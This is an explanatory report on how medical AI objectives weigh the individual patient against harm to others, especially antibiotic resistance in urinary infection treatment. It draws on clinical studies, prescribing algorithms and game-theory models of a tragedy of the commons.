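# Individual patient benefit and harm to others in the objectives of medical AI

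## Medical AI objectives and the people they leave out

A medical AI system is a computer program that helps a clinician or patient decide about tests, diagnoses or treatments. It ranks the options by its objective, which is the quantity its developers build or train it to maximize. This quantity usually concerns the patient being treated, such as her survival or the cure of her infection. But medical decisions also affect other people. An antibiotic that cures one patient also favours resistant bacteria, which the same drug will fail to kill in someone else. A hospital patient who carries a dangerous microbe can pass it to other patients, and a vaccinated child protects unvaccinated classmates. Whether and how the objective should count these effects is a question of ethics and economics as much as engineering.

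### How a clinical system gets its objective

The oldest approach to medical AI is to write rules. Early "expert systems" turned specialists' knowledge into if/then statements, as Talianu, Fraser-Krauss and colleagues (2025) recount in *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*. A rule has no explicit quantity to maximise, and the people who wrote it weighed the benefits and harms beforehand. A rule such as "for a bladder infection without fever, start with the narrow drug" may already reflect a concern for people other than the patient, even though that concern is never given a number.

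Most newer systems learn to predict an outcome. Developers feed the program past records, each labelled with what happened, and adjust it until its predictions match the labels. In a review, Talianu and colleagues found 37 papers on AI for bacterial infection, published between 2006 and 2025. The diagnostic and sepsis models in those papers predict outcomes such as whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, whether sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) will set in within hours, or whether the patient will die within 30 days. All of these outcomes concern the patient whose record the model was given. They note that decisions about infection have consequences for "wider society", but these models do not predict those consequences.

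A predictor is trained for accuracy rather than for anyone's health. Health becomes a consideration when someone decides how to use the prediction, such as where to set an alarm threshold or whether to recommend the drug with the highest predicted chance of working. That decision can be a single line of code or a doctor's habit in reading the screen. It is easy to overlook, and people often leave out the effects on anyone other than the patient at this step.

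In reinforcement learning, a third method, the program learns which actions earn the most reward, a number the developers assign to each outcome. A reward of +1 when the patient survives and −1 when she dies reflects only what happens to that patient. The developers could also subtract something for each day on a drug that doctors want to use sparingly. The method works with either reward, so the developers decide which to use.

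Chatbots have a fourth source, graders' judgement. People (often doctors) or other AI models score a chatbot's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is then the graders' approval. If graders are told to judge whether an answer is safe and helpful for the person asking, the objective is close to patient-only, even if no one intended that.

### What a patient-only objective counts

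In economics, an externality is an effect of a decision on people who are not party to it. It can be harmful, like drug resistance, or beneficial, like the protection a vaccinated person gives to others. A patient-only objective leaves out both kinds.

A patient-only objective still includes the harm to the woman if a course of antibiotics makes her own next infection harder to treat, along with the drug's side effects. Modlin (2024), in *How to Mitigate Community Harms of Antibacterial Resistance With Patient-Centered Care*, scores the choice to give or withhold an antibiotic by its effects on one patient, and includes a small credit for sparing that patient a resistant infection later. Withholding an antibiotic can therefore score better even when only the patient counts. The objective omits the harm from resistance to her household, other patients and strangers.

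### How resistance arises and what it costs

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Antimicrobial resistance* includes viruses, fungi and parasites in its definition, but the largest estimates and the argument over prescribing concern bacteria.

Antibiotic resistance becomes more common through natural selection. In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or gene that lets them survive a given drug. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply. This happens at the site of the infection and also in the gut, where swallowed antibiotics reach vast numbers of harmless bacteria. Bacteria can then pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species, on small loops of DNA. People spread the resistant strains through touch, surfaces, food and water, mostly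 without falling ill themselves. Months or years later, one of those strains causes an infection in someone else, and the usual drug fails.

Careful prescribing slows this process but does not stop it. Modlin writes that even appropriate use causes a minute loss of effectiveness, which adds up across communities and generations. Littmann and Viens (2015), in *The Ethical Significance of Antimicrobial Resistance*, call resistance an inevitable by-product of widespread use and point out that the people who would benefit from restraint may live thousands of kilometres away or not yet exist. They also put the share of the world's antibiotics that went to animal and fish farming at around half. That figure is old, but a system advising doctors still affects only part of the problem.

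The most complete estimate of deaths from antibiotic resistance comes from the Global Burden of Disease project. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there were 1.14 million attributable deaths and 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021. Attributable deaths are those that would not have occurred if the same infections had responded to drugs. Associated deaths are those that would not have occurred without the resistant infections. Many papers still quote the 2019 figures, which were 1.27 million and 4.95 million. The fall is weak evidence of progress, since infections other than COVID-19 dropped notably in 2020 and 2021. The attributable count is probably the better fit for a question about prescribing, because an extra course of antibiotics mainly changes whether later infections respond to treatment and has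 less effect on how many occur.

In the study's central forecast, attributable deaths reach 1.91 million a year in 2050 and associated deaths 8.22 million. The totals for 2025 to 2050 are 39 million attributable and 169 million associated deaths, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026). Annual deaths rise by about 70% between 2022 and 2050, but years of healthy life lost rise by only 9% because the deaths shift towards people over 70, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes no rise. Anyone who wants to include resistance in an objective therefore has to choose a unit first, and that choice affects how much the harm is forecast to grow.

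Naghavi and colleagues also modelled a future with better care for severe infections and access to antibiotics, and found that it would avert 92 million deaths by 2050. So too little treatment is also dangerous, and prescribing fewer antibiotics is not all that the rest of the world needs from a prescriber.

Those numbers come from statistical models, which estimate figures for countries that have no data. WHO's surveillance system instead collects laboratory results. WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million confirmed infections. The Pan American Health Organization's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025) puts the resistant share of laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 at one in six overall, one in three in WHO's South-East Asian and Eastern Mediterranean regions, and one in seven in the Americas.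 La Nouvelle Tribune reports that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations that WHO tracks. However, 48% of countries reported no data for 2023, and about half of those that did report lacked systems to produce reliable figures. Doctors are also more likely to send a sample to the laboratory when a patient is very ill or a first drug has failed, so the resistant share among all infections is probably lower than one in six.

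In its *Antimicrobial Resistance Threats Reports*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now puts the yearly US toll at 9.7 million infections and 50,800 deaths. The 2019 edition reported nearly 44,000 deaths, but CDC has since changed its methods and warns against comparing the totals. The new total also includes 11,339 deaths from *C. difficile*, a gut infection, as Discover Magazine's *New CDC Report Puts Drug-Resistant Infections at 9.7 Million and 50,800 Deaths* points out. The bacterium is not typically resistant, but CDC lists it because antibiotic use and the spread of germs drive it too. One prescription can therefore harm both the patient who takes the drug and the people near her.

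### The running case: choosing a drug before the results are in

A woman comes to a clinic with burning pain when she urinates, and the doctor suspects a bladder infection. A laboratory can grow the bacteria from a urine sample and test which drugs kill them, but that takes a day or more, and she wants relief now. Treatment that a doctor chooses before the results arrive is called empirical treatment. In much of the world, the results never arrive. Only 36% of countries report having a national reference laboratory equipped to test a set list of bacteria and fungi, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

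The doctor can choose between two drugs. The narrow-spectrum drug, which acts on few kinds of bacteria, has an 80% chance of working, and the broad-spectrum drug, which acts on many kinds, has a 95% chance. These percentages are hypothetical, and real ones vary with the place and the drug, but they are plausible. AMR Insights' *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) puts the resistant share of urinary infections worldwide at roughly one in three.

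Broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to work right away, but they are also the ones that most need to be used sparingly, because they promote resistance in more kinds of bacteria and doctors rely on them when an infection is severe or simpler drugs have failed. WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups along these lines. Access drugs are the first choices for common infections, Watch drugs carry a higher risk of promoting resistance and suit fewer conditions, and Reserve drugs are the last resort. Nitrofurantoin, a narrow-spectrum drug commonly used for bladder infections, is in the Access group, while ciprofloxacin, a broad-spectrum drug, is in the Watch group. Antibiotic stewardship is the organised effort to use antibiotics only when patients need them, and to use the narrowest drug that meets that need. Its tools include local guidelines, approval steps for certain drugs, preset treatment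 lengths and audits of individual prescribers.

Suppose the two drugs have the same side effects and cost the woman the same. Of 100 women like her, the narrow drug would fail in 20 and the broad drug in 5. Failure usually means more days of pain and a second prescription, and occasionally the infection spreads to the kidneys. Under a patient-only objective, the broad drug is the better choice. It would still be the better choice if it worked in 81% of women and the narrow drug in 80%, because the objective doesn't count harm to others.

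### How the effects on others differ

Antibiotics are the main example in what follows, but two other decisions test whether an answer that suits them holds more widely.

| Decision | Effect on others | Who feels it | How soon | How traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an antibiotic | Harmful through resistance; beneficial where the cure stops an infection from spreading | Close contacts, then strangers, including people abroad and people not yet born | Weeks for contacts, years or decades for the rest | Almost never to a single course |
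| Isolating a carrier in hospital | Beneficial, with the burden on the isolated patient | Patients and staff on the same ward | Days to weeks | Often, if a laboratory can match the strains |
| Vaccinating | Beneficial, usually on top of a benefit to the person vaccinated | Contacts and the community, above all people whom the vaccine cannot protect directly | Weeks to years | Rarely to a single dose, though visible in infection rates |

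An objective that counts only the patient makes the antibiotic look better than it is for people overall, and makes isolation and vaccination look worse. Harm to others is also hard to trace in the records developers use to train these systems. The woman's record will show whether her infection cleared up, but not who later caught bacteria descended from those she carried home. A developer who wants to count that harm must use an estimate from another source.

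### Ignore, price or limit

Should effects on people other than the patient enter the system's objective, and if so, how? There are three candidate answers.

The first option is to leave harm to others out of the objective. The objective covers only the patient, and nobody restricts what the system may recommend, so the woman gets the broad-spectrum antibiotic. Society deals with resistance by other means, such as new drugs, cleaner hospitals or less antibiotic use on farms.

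The second is to put a price on them inside each decision. The system then has an integrated objective, which adds effects on others to effects on the patient, each with a weight. Let *L* be the loss to the woman if her first drug fails, and *H* the extra harm to others from a broad course compared with a narrow one, in the same unit. The broad drug lowers her risk of failure by 15 percentage points, so the system recommends it only if

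0.15 × *L* > λ × *H*

where the weight λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the objective is patient-only again, and at 1 a harm to a stranger counts as much as an equal harm to her. *H* depends on the price of resistance, the estimated harm to others from one more course of each drug, which the global death tolls do not supply, since they are totals.

The third is to leave the objective patient-only and set an institutional limit around it, such as a rule, a cap, an approval step or a restricted menu. A hospital might take the broad drug off the list for bladder infections without fever. The system then recommends the best remaining option for the woman, which is the narrow drug. Her 15 points are still weighed against the harm to others, but a committee does this in advance for all patients like her.

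## How much of the conflict between patient and public is real

In the running case, the woman does best on the broad drug, and other people do best if she takes the narrow one. Two simplifications make that conflict look larger than it is. The example ignores her interests after this infection clears. It also assumes the narrow drug has the same 80% chance of working for every woman, although a doctor with good records could often tell who is likely to need the broad one.

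A system built only to clear the current infection ignores both what the drug does to the same patient next month and what it does to other people. These two faults are easy to confuse. A developer can correct the first using the patient's own records, and even someone who thinks medicine should serve only the patient has good reason to want that. Correcting the second requires deciding how much weight to give the effects on other people.

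### What an antibiotic does to the same patient later

People who have recently taken an antibiotic are more likely to carry bacteria that resist it. Costelloe and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of antibiotic prescribing in primary care on antimicrobial resistance*, pooled five studies of urinary bacteria with 14,348 participants. The odds of resistance were 2.5 times as high in people who had taken an antibiotic within the past two months, and 1.33 times as high within the past twelve months. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these ratios overstate the change in risk. People who had taken no antibiotic had about a 31% chance of resistance (odds of 0.44). The ratios therefore imply a chance of roughly 52% for people who had taken one within two months, and 37% within twelve.

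Most of the 24 studies in the review were observational, and the pooled figures are unadjusted. Patients who take many antibiotics are often sicker to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. But adjustment made little difference where the reviewers could check it. For antibiotics taken in the past three months, the ratio was 2.17 with adjustment and 2.48 without. The review also includes a randomised trial that gave healthy volunteers one of two common antibiotics. After a week, their odds of carrying resistant bacteria were 12.2 times as high as in the comparison group, and after six months they were still 2.2 times as high. The drugs therefore cause resistance in the people who take them, and the effect fades.

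Carrying resistant bacteria is harmless until they cause an infection. In *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections*, Stracy, Snitser and colleagues (2022) examined 140,349 urinary infections treated with a single antibiotic, using records from Maccabi Healthcare Services, an Israeli health organisation. They counted a second positive sample 4 to 28 days after the first as an early recurrence. Even when the bacteria were susceptible to the drug, 9.2% of infections recurred. Compared with no treatment, such a drug lowered the overall risk of recurrence but raised the risk of a recurrence that was resistant to it.

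The new resistance mostly came from bacteria the patient was probably already carrying. Stracy and colleagues sequenced 1,113 bacterial samples from 510 patients with early recurrences. In 93% of the cases where an *E. coli* infection had become resistant, a different strain had replaced the original one, and in no case had the original strain become resistant through a point mutation. The new strain probably came from the patient's own gut, which makes the risk predictable. A patient whose earlier infections resisted a drug is more likely to relapse with a resistant infection after taking it, even if her current infection responds to it.

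Stracy and colleagues then trained a model for each antibiotic to predict this risk. They estimated that resistant recurrences of urinary infections would have fallen by 70% if each patient had received the matching drug with the lowest predicted risk. Some of that fall could come from using certain drugs more often, so they repeated the estimate with the doctors' overall mix of drugs held fixed, changing only which patient got which drug. The estimated fall was still 48%. The system's objective includes only the patient, and even with a one-month horizon it would prescribe differently from the doctors.

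These estimates come from past records, and no patient received the recommended drugs. The method also chooses among drugs that laboratory tests have shown to work, whereas the woman in the clinic has no test results yet. The harm the method avoids is fairly small in absolute terms. About 9.6% of treated infections recurred early, and a little over 30% of those had gained resistance, or about 3 in every 100 treated patients.

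Side effects also matter over the longer term. Fluoroquinolones, broad-spectrum antibiotics such as ciprofloxacin, can cause tendon rupture and nerve damage and raise the risk of *C. difficile* infection, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*. *Use of Machine Learning to Assess the Management of Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection* (Jones, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compared insurance claims from women around Philadelphia who had taken different drugs for a simple urinary infection. Per 1,000 women, the first-line drugs (nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole) were associated with 3.5 fewer cases of acute kidney injury than fluoroquinolones and about 1.5 fewer of diarrhoea, but 3.8 more skin reactions. Rates of *C. difficile* infection did not differ, and tendon and nerve damage were not among the outcomes. For most women with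 a simple infection, common side effects therefore give only a weak reason to prefer either group of drugs.

The effect of a longer horizon on the running case is easiest to see in the rule from the previous section. Let *F* be the extra later harm to the woman herself from the broad drug compared with the narrow one, in the same unit as *L* and *H*. The system now recommends the broad drug only if

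0.15 × *L* − *F* > λ × *H*

Even with λ at 0, *F* can change the recommendation. Suppose that a resistant recurrence is about as bad for her as a failed first drug, and that the broad drug causes 3 more such recurrences per 100 women than the narrow one. Then *F* is 0.03 × *L*, and the broad drug's advantage falls from 15 points to 12, so she should still take it. With an advantage of only one point, as in the comparison of 81% with 80%, *F* would have reversed the choice. A longer horizon therefore shifts the recommendation to the narrow drug only when the broad drug's immediate advantage is small.

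Even 3 points may overstate the narrow drug's advantage. Costelloe and colleagues found no consistent difference between antibiotics in how much resistance they caused in the patient, though many of the comparisons were too small to detect one. Their review is therefore stronger evidence for withholding unnecessary antibiotics than for choosing narrow ones. They also found more resistance after several courses than after one. A woman whose narrow drug fails will usually need a second course, so her own risk of future resistance is another reason to avoid that failure.

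Measuring a patient's outcomes over a longer period also misses harm that fades in the patient but continues in other people. In *Effect of antibiotic prescribing on antibiotic resistance in individual children*, Chung, Perera and colleagues (2007) followed 119 children with respiratory infections in Oxfordshire. Two weeks after a course of amoxicillin, 67% of samples of *Haemophilus*, a bacterium that lives in the nose and throat, contained a mobile piece of DNA that confers resistance, compared with 36% in children who had taken no antibiotic. By twelve weeks the difference had disappeared. Chung and colleagues concluded that the effect is temporary in each child but enough to keep resistance high in the population. An objective that covered each child's whole life would still include only a few weeks of extra risk to that child.

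### Treating as many infections with fewer prescriptions

Doctors also prescribe many antibiotics that do the patient no good, and cutting those prescriptions creates no conflict between patient and public. But it is hard to tell which ones they are before the laboratory result arrives. Ribers and Ullrich, in *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, studied this problem in 65,919 visits to Danish family doctors for a suspected urinary infection. In each visit, the doctor sent a urine sample to a laboratory and could either prescribe immediately or wait for the result, which took 3.1 days on average. Doctors prescribed immediately for 61% of the patients who turned out to have a bacterial infection and for 26% of those who did not.

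Ribers and Ullrich score each decision with a simple formula. Let *y* be 1 if the patient has a bacterial infection and 0 if not, and let *d* be 1 if the doctor prescribes at once and 0 if she waits. The cost of leaving an infection untreated until the result arrives is *a*, and the social cost of one prescription, through resistance, is *b*. (They write α and β.) Then

payoff = −*a* × *y* × (1 − *d*) − *b* × *d*

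| | Prescribe at once | Wait for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | −*b* | −*a* |
| No bacterial infection | −*b* | 0 |

The doctor does not know *y*. If the chance of infection is *p*, waiting costs *p* × *a* on average and prescribing costs *b*, so she should prescribe when *p* is above *b*/*a*. Two people who disagree about the harm of resistance will therefore disagree about how likely an infection must be before a doctor treats it. Ribers and Ullrich had no way to observe *a* or *b*. They looked instead for a change that people could accept whatever values they held. Added up over all patients, the effect of a new prescribing policy is

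change in payoff = *a* × (change in infections treated at once) − *b* × (change in prescriptions)

If the policy treats more infections with fewer prescriptions, both parts of the sum improve, so the policy is better for any positive *a* and *b*. This is also true if it treats the same number of infections with fewer prescriptions.

To find such a policy, they trained an algorithm on each patient's age, past prescriptions, earlier test results and other records. Its predictions were only moderately good. Given one infected and one uninfected patient, it ranked the infected one higher about 72% of the time, so they let it decide only the clearer cases. Patients with a predicted risk of 32% or less would wait for laboratory results, those at about 60% or more would get an antibiotic immediately, and the doctor would decide for the 53% of patients in between. Applied to 48,406 visits from 2011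 and 2012, this policy would have cut antibiotic use by 8.1%, and prescriptions to patients without a bacterial infection by 20.3%, while treating the same number of infections immediately.

That result depended on the doctors. When Ribers and Ullrich gave the algorithm every decision and required it to treat as many infections as before, antibiotic use rose by 7.1%. Doctors can ask about symptoms and test urine with a dipstick, but the algorithm's data included neither the patients' answers nor the dipstick readings. This information helped most when predictions were in the middle range, where they were least certain.

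These results come from a simulation that assumes doctors would follow the policy. Ribers and Ullrich fitted the two cut-offs to the same years on which they tested them, although cut-offs fitted to earlier data worked about as well if updated at least every six months. In the worst case they considered, where every infected patient who waits gets an antibiotic later, the total reduction in antibiotic use shrinks to 5.3%. In an earlier version of the work, *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019), Ribers and Ullrich argued that Denmark's result is probably a lower bound for other countries because Denmark already uses so few antibiotics.

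However, a policy that is better in total can be worse for particular patients. Under this one, 1,820 infected patients whom the doctors had made to wait would get an antibiotic at once. Since the number of infections treated at once stays the same, another 1,820 infected patients, about one in six of those the doctors had treated at once, would now have to wait. The policy also treats more infections among women and fewer among men. Separate cut-offs for each group can prevent this shift, and antibiotic use still falls by 6.1 to 8.1%.

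Whether those patients have a complaint depends partly on what their doctor owed them before anyone knew the result. The evidence on side effects and later resistance shows that some of the harm from a prescription falls on the patient. The formula leaves out this harm, so a patient-only version, with *b* set to 0, would prescribe to everyone with a suspected infection. For someone with a low chance of infection, waiting may be in her own interest, even if she later turns out to have been infected.

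### Choosing a narrower drug that still works

Prediction can also help choose between two drugs. Suppose the woman's clinic sees 100 patients like her, and its records separate them into two groups. The narrow drug has a 95% chance of working in 70 of them and a 45% chance in the other 30, so the average is still 80%. If the clinic gives the narrow drug to the 70 and the broad drug to the 30, about 5 first treatments fail, the same number as if all 100 had taken the broad drug. Broad-spectrum use falls by 70%, and no patient faces a higher risk. These numbers are invented, and real predictions separate patients less cleanly.

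*A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes models that predict which drugs will work against a simple urinary infection and an algorithm that recommends the narrowest drug likely to succeed. This early demonstration used the records of 3,629 patients from 2014 to 2016. The algorithm chose 67% fewer second-line drugs, which are mostly broader, than the doctors did, and 18% fewer drugs that the bacteria resisted. Its design already favors narrow drugs, and later systems give resistance an explicit weight. But the drop in ineffective treatment shows that the doctors' heavier use of broad drugs did not give their patients better treatment overall.

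That algorithm was not used to treat patients, but doctors at Maccabi do use a later tool, UTI Smart-Set (UTIS). Shapiro Ben David, Romano and colleagues (2025) evaluate it in *AI driven decision support reduces antibiotic mismatches and inappropriate use*. UTIS combines predictions of resistance with the patient's data and clinical guidelines, and gives the doctor a ready-made set of orders. Between June 2021 and August 2022, doctors recorded 171,010 urinary infections and used the tool in 75,630 cases where they prescribed an antibiotic. They accepted 66.0% of its recommendations.

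In 19,287 cases, a urine culture showed whether the drug matched the bacteria. When doctors had followed the recommendation, the drug was a mismatch in 8.9% of cases, compared with 14.2% otherwise. The gap was wider among women over 50, whose mismatch rate was 55.6% lower when doctors had followed the recommendation. Shapiro Ben David and colleagues also report that ciprofloxacin use was 6.4%, compared with 32.9% in the comparison group. If the tool caused both differences, patients got drugs that were more likely to work, and other people were spared much of the harm from ciprofloxacin.

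The comparison cannot establish that. Doctors chose when to follow the advice, and the abstract mentions no random assignment or statistical adjustment. Doctors are likely to override the tool for patients with complicated histories, whose infections are harder to match with any drug. That alone would raise the mismatch rate among the overrides. Doctors may also send more cultures for difficult infections, so the 19,287 cases may not resemble the rest.

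The ciprofloxacin figures are even harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the abstract which group the 32.9% describes. If the group consists of cases where doctors rejected the advice, much of the difference could arise because doctors who want to prescribe ciprofloxacin will override a tool that rarely recommends it. If the group comes from an earlier period, other changes in prescribing could have contributed to the difference.

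*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, a review, rightly values the UTIS study for measuring what doctors did as well as how accurately a model predicted. But a match between drug and infection is a laboratory outcome, and does not show that the patient recovered sooner. A second review, *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, finds that such prescribing studies suggest operational value but do not establish a benefit to patients. The evidence is stronger for simpler prompts in hospitals, which reduced broad-spectrum antibiotic use without lengthening patients' stays in a randomised trial (Gohil, 2024).

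Jones and colleagues counted return visits, which are closer to what matters to the patient. Their claims data cover 57,585 simple urinary infections in 49,037 women between 2012 and 2021. Doctors prescribed a first-line drug in 61% of cases and a fluoroquinolone in 37%. The women on fluoroquinolones were eight years older on average and had more other illnesses, so a raw comparison would have made fluoroquinolones look worse than they are. To make the groups comparable, Jones and colleagues used machine learning to estimate each woman's chance of getting each type of drug, and weighted the cases accordingly.

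After this adjustment, women on first-line drugs were 1.78 percentage points less likely to return within 30 days with a urinary infection, kidney infection or sepsis. As a check, Jones and colleagues compared the groups on hernias, fractures and a benign breast condition, which the choice of antibiotic should not affect, and found no difference. The groups could still differ in some hidden way, and a return visit can also mean that the patient did not tolerate the drug. Still, the result counts against a premise of the running case, because the broad drug had no advantage for the average woman in these data that could be weighed against the harm to others.

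Jones and colleagues call this surprising, since doctors have generally thought fluoroquinolones were at least as effective. They suggest that resistance to fluoroquinolones may have become common, while resistance to nitrofurantoin has stayed low. Doctors also tend to avoid trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole where resistance to it is high. Past use of the broad drugs may therefore have eroded the advantage that made them attractive. But the finding is an average, and Jones and colleagues make an exception for women who have a history of resistance or intolerance, or who live where resistance is high.

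### The patients who still gain at others' expense

Some conflict remains, because for some patients the broad drug, or immediate treatment, is the better choice even after counting their own future and using the best available prediction. None of these studies set out to measure how many such patients there are, but two give a rough idea.

In the data of Kanjilal and colleagues, the algorithm switched 1,157 patients from a second-line drug to a first-line one. The first-line drug would have worked for 1,066 of them and failed for the other 91, who make up 8% of the switched patients and 2.5% of all patients in the test. The switch may have harmed fewer than 91, because the broader second-line drug their doctors chose would have failed for some of them too. The algorithm also found a working first-line drug for 183 patients whose doctors had chosen a first-line drug that would not work.

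Few patients turn out to be worse off, but nobody can identify them beforehand. At the time of the decision, the conflict concerns everyone whose chances are even slightly better on the broad drug. That could be most of the 1,157, or nearly a third of the patients tested. On average, they would give up at most 8 percentage points, about half the 15 points in the running case.

In their Danish study, Ribers and Ullrich calculate that cutting antibiotic use by 20%, instead of the 8.1% that keeps the number of treated infections constant, would delay treatment for 10.8% of the infected patients whom doctors had treated at once. In their two years of data, that is about 1,230 patients, in exchange for roughly 2,250 fewer initial prescriptions. The further cut is worthwhile only if the harm to others from one prescription is more than about half the harm to a patient from waiting three days with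 an untreated infection. That threshold is higher once the antibiotics that many of these patients get later are included. Deciding whether to make the further cut therefore requires values for *a* and *b*.

The UTIS study and the claims data report averages, so they do not show how many patients would have done better on broad drugs. A minority could still have done better on them even if the average failure rate was lower on narrow drugs. The evidence is thinner for more serious infections. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?*, a systematic review, describes a decision-support system for bloodstream infections that allowed narrower drugs in 78% of cases while reducing inadequate treatment. The result varied with the minimum probability of success that the system required for a drug. Someone has to choose that minimum, and treating a bloodstream infection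 with the wrong drug can be fatal.

Faster tests would shrink the group further. AZoLifeSciences' *Four Hour UTI Test Outperforms Hospital Cultures on Speed and Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that reads bacterial DNA directly from urine and predicts which drugs will work in about four hours, instead of two to four days. If the woman could wait that long, the doctor would rarely need to choose a drug based on averages.

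Until then, much depends on her history. If she has had no resistant infections and lives where resistance is low, the findings of Jones and colleagues support giving her the narrow drug for her own sake. If her last infection resisted the narrow drug, the broad one may help her so much that even giving harm to others a large weight would not change the choice. The choice is harder between these cases, when the broad drug would improve her chances by a few percentage points, because better prediction cannot settle whether that gain justifies the harm to others.

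## Why many patient-only decisions can leave all patients worse off

A woman who takes the broad drug for a gain of a few percentage points does very little harm to anyone else, but the harm becomes serious when every patient like her does the same. Each choice can be best for the patient concerned, yet together the choices can leave every patient worse off than if all had held back. This is a social dilemma, which economists also call a tragedy of the commons when the choices use up something shared, such as a fishery or a drug's effectiveness.

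### A group of 1,000 people

Suppose a course of antibiotics gives its patient 1 unit of health but, through resistance, reduces the health of each of 1,000 people, including the patient, by 0.002 units. If only one patient takes a course, she gains 0.998 units, but the group loses 1 because resistance causes a total loss of 1,000 × 0.002 = 2. If all 1,000 take a course, each gains 1 unit from their own course but loses 2 from resistance, leaving everyone 1 unit worse off.

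| Her result | Nobody else takes a course | Everybody else does |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a course | 0.998 | −1 |
| She goes without | 0 | −1.998 |

The patient is better off by 0.998 if she takes the course, whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Skipping the course would not protect her from the effects of the others' courses, so a doctor who cares only about her will always prescribe it.

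With a benefit *b* to the patient, a cost *c* to each person and *N* people, the dilemma arises when

*c* < *b* < *N* × *c*

Here, 0.002 is less than 1, and 1 is less than 2. If each course cost each person only 0.0005, the total cost would be 0.5, and everyone would end at +0.5 by taking one. Resistance would still do harm, but there would be no dilemma. (Whether a share as small as 0.002 matters morally is a separate question.)

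### Prescribing as a game

Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019), in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance*, cite a survey in which 96% of 1,530 infectious disease professionals in the US thought over-prescribing could end in a tragedy of the commons. But the survey paper, *Antibiotic Use as a Tragedy of the Commons*, notes that mathematical models have rarely provided evidence for this.

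Colman and colleagues set out to supply the proof. The doctors in their game see patients with symptoms, cannot tell whether bacteria are the cause, and want only to keep their own patients from serious illness. Let φ be the chance that the infection is bacterial, and *q* the share of patients with symptoms who currently get antibiotics. As *q* rises, resistance spreads and the drugs work less well. The game assumes that this happens in a straight line, from full effectiveness when nobody takes antibiotics to none when everybody does. If an untreated bacterial infection scores −1, then

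payoff from prescribing = −φ × *q*

payoff from not prescribing = −φ

Prescribing is better for the patient whenever *q*, the share of patients treated, is below 1, so every doctor prescribes, and *q* rises until the drugs no longer work. If all the doctors instead agreed to treat the same share *q* of their patients, the average payoff would be −φ × (1 − *q* + *q*²). This equals −φ if they treat everyone or no one, and −0.75φ if they treat half. Treating half would therefore prevent a quarter of the serious illness, while treating everyone leaves patients no better off than if antibiotics did not exist.

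The figure of one half comes from the straight line and is not an estimate for real practice. It stays the same whether 10% or 90% of patients have a bacterial infection, because the doctors in the game cannot tell which patients have one. Real doctors can to some extent, and the Danish data showed that they are also more restrained than the game predicts.

Whether there is a dilemma also depends on how much effectiveness the drugs lose. If they kept more than half of their effectiveness even when everyone took them, treating everyone would be best for everyone. Colman and colleagues write that a weaker link between use and resistance would not drastically affect their main results, but their list of limitations shows that it can.

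Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, had already found that the answer depends on the infection. They built two models in which people catch ordinary or resistant bacteria from one another. In the simpler model, more treatment leads to more resistant infections but prevents even more ordinary ones, so overuse never causes a tragedy of the commons.

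Their other model adds a mild stage that can turn severe, and they use it to examine whether doctors should treat the mild stage. Treating more mild infections can help both the patient and the community, but it can harm both when treatment often creates resistance that spreads easily. If resistance arises often but spreads poorly, treatment harms the patient, who may develop a severe infection that the drug can no longer cure, but helps other people, who are infected less often. A tragedy is possible when resistance arises rarely and spreads easily, because the patient then gets much of the benefit and other people much of the harm. Once resistant bacteria have replaced the ordinary ones, further treatment makes no difference to anyone.

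Porco and colleagues chose their numbers to show the range of outcomes, so their models can't be used to estimate how common tragedies are. The models also don't describe bladder infections, the running case in this report. Still, that case looks closest to the tragedy, because few treated patients in the Israeli records had a newly resistant recurrence and resistant gut bacteria spread easily.

Better diagnosis does not remove the dilemma where it exists, because ending it would still mean that some patients go without a drug that would help them. The number of such patients depends on how quickly use makes the drugs less effective. Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, describe this rate as unknown. New drugs and better infection control could reduce the number of patients who go without.

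### Does restraint work?

The case for limiting antibiotic use is strongest if resistance falls when use falls. Albert (2015) derives the exact condition for this in *Strategic Dynamics of Antibiotic Use and the Evolution of Antibiotic-Resistant Infections*. Resistance often weakens bacteria, so in his model untreated resistant infections clear up slightly faster than untreated ordinary ones. Let *g* be this difference in the chance of recovery, and let *h* be the amount by which the drug raises the chance of recovery from an ordinary infection. The drug loses effectiveness when doctors treat more than *g*/*h* of all infected people, and regains it when they treat fewer. If *g* were 5 percentage points and *h* were 25, the threshold would be 20%. If resistance did not weaken the bacteria, *g* would be 0, so any use would make the drug less effective and even stopping use would not restore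 it.

Evidence is mixed on which case is typical. Chen and Fu (2018), in *Social learning of prescribing behavior can promote population optimum of antibiotic use*, cite studies in which national guidelines reduced antibiotic use and resistance fell significantly. They also cite laboratory work in which bacteria evolved to offset the burden of resistance, or kept it because other drugs continued to favour it. Albert compares pneumococcal infections in the Nashville area and Baltimore from 2003 to 2009. In the Nashville area, which had started a campaign to reduce antibiotic use in 2001, penicillin-resistant infections fell and treatable ones rose. In Baltimore the opposite happened. A comparison of two places cannot show that the campaign caused the difference, and the rise in treatable infections in Nashville would offset some of any benefit.

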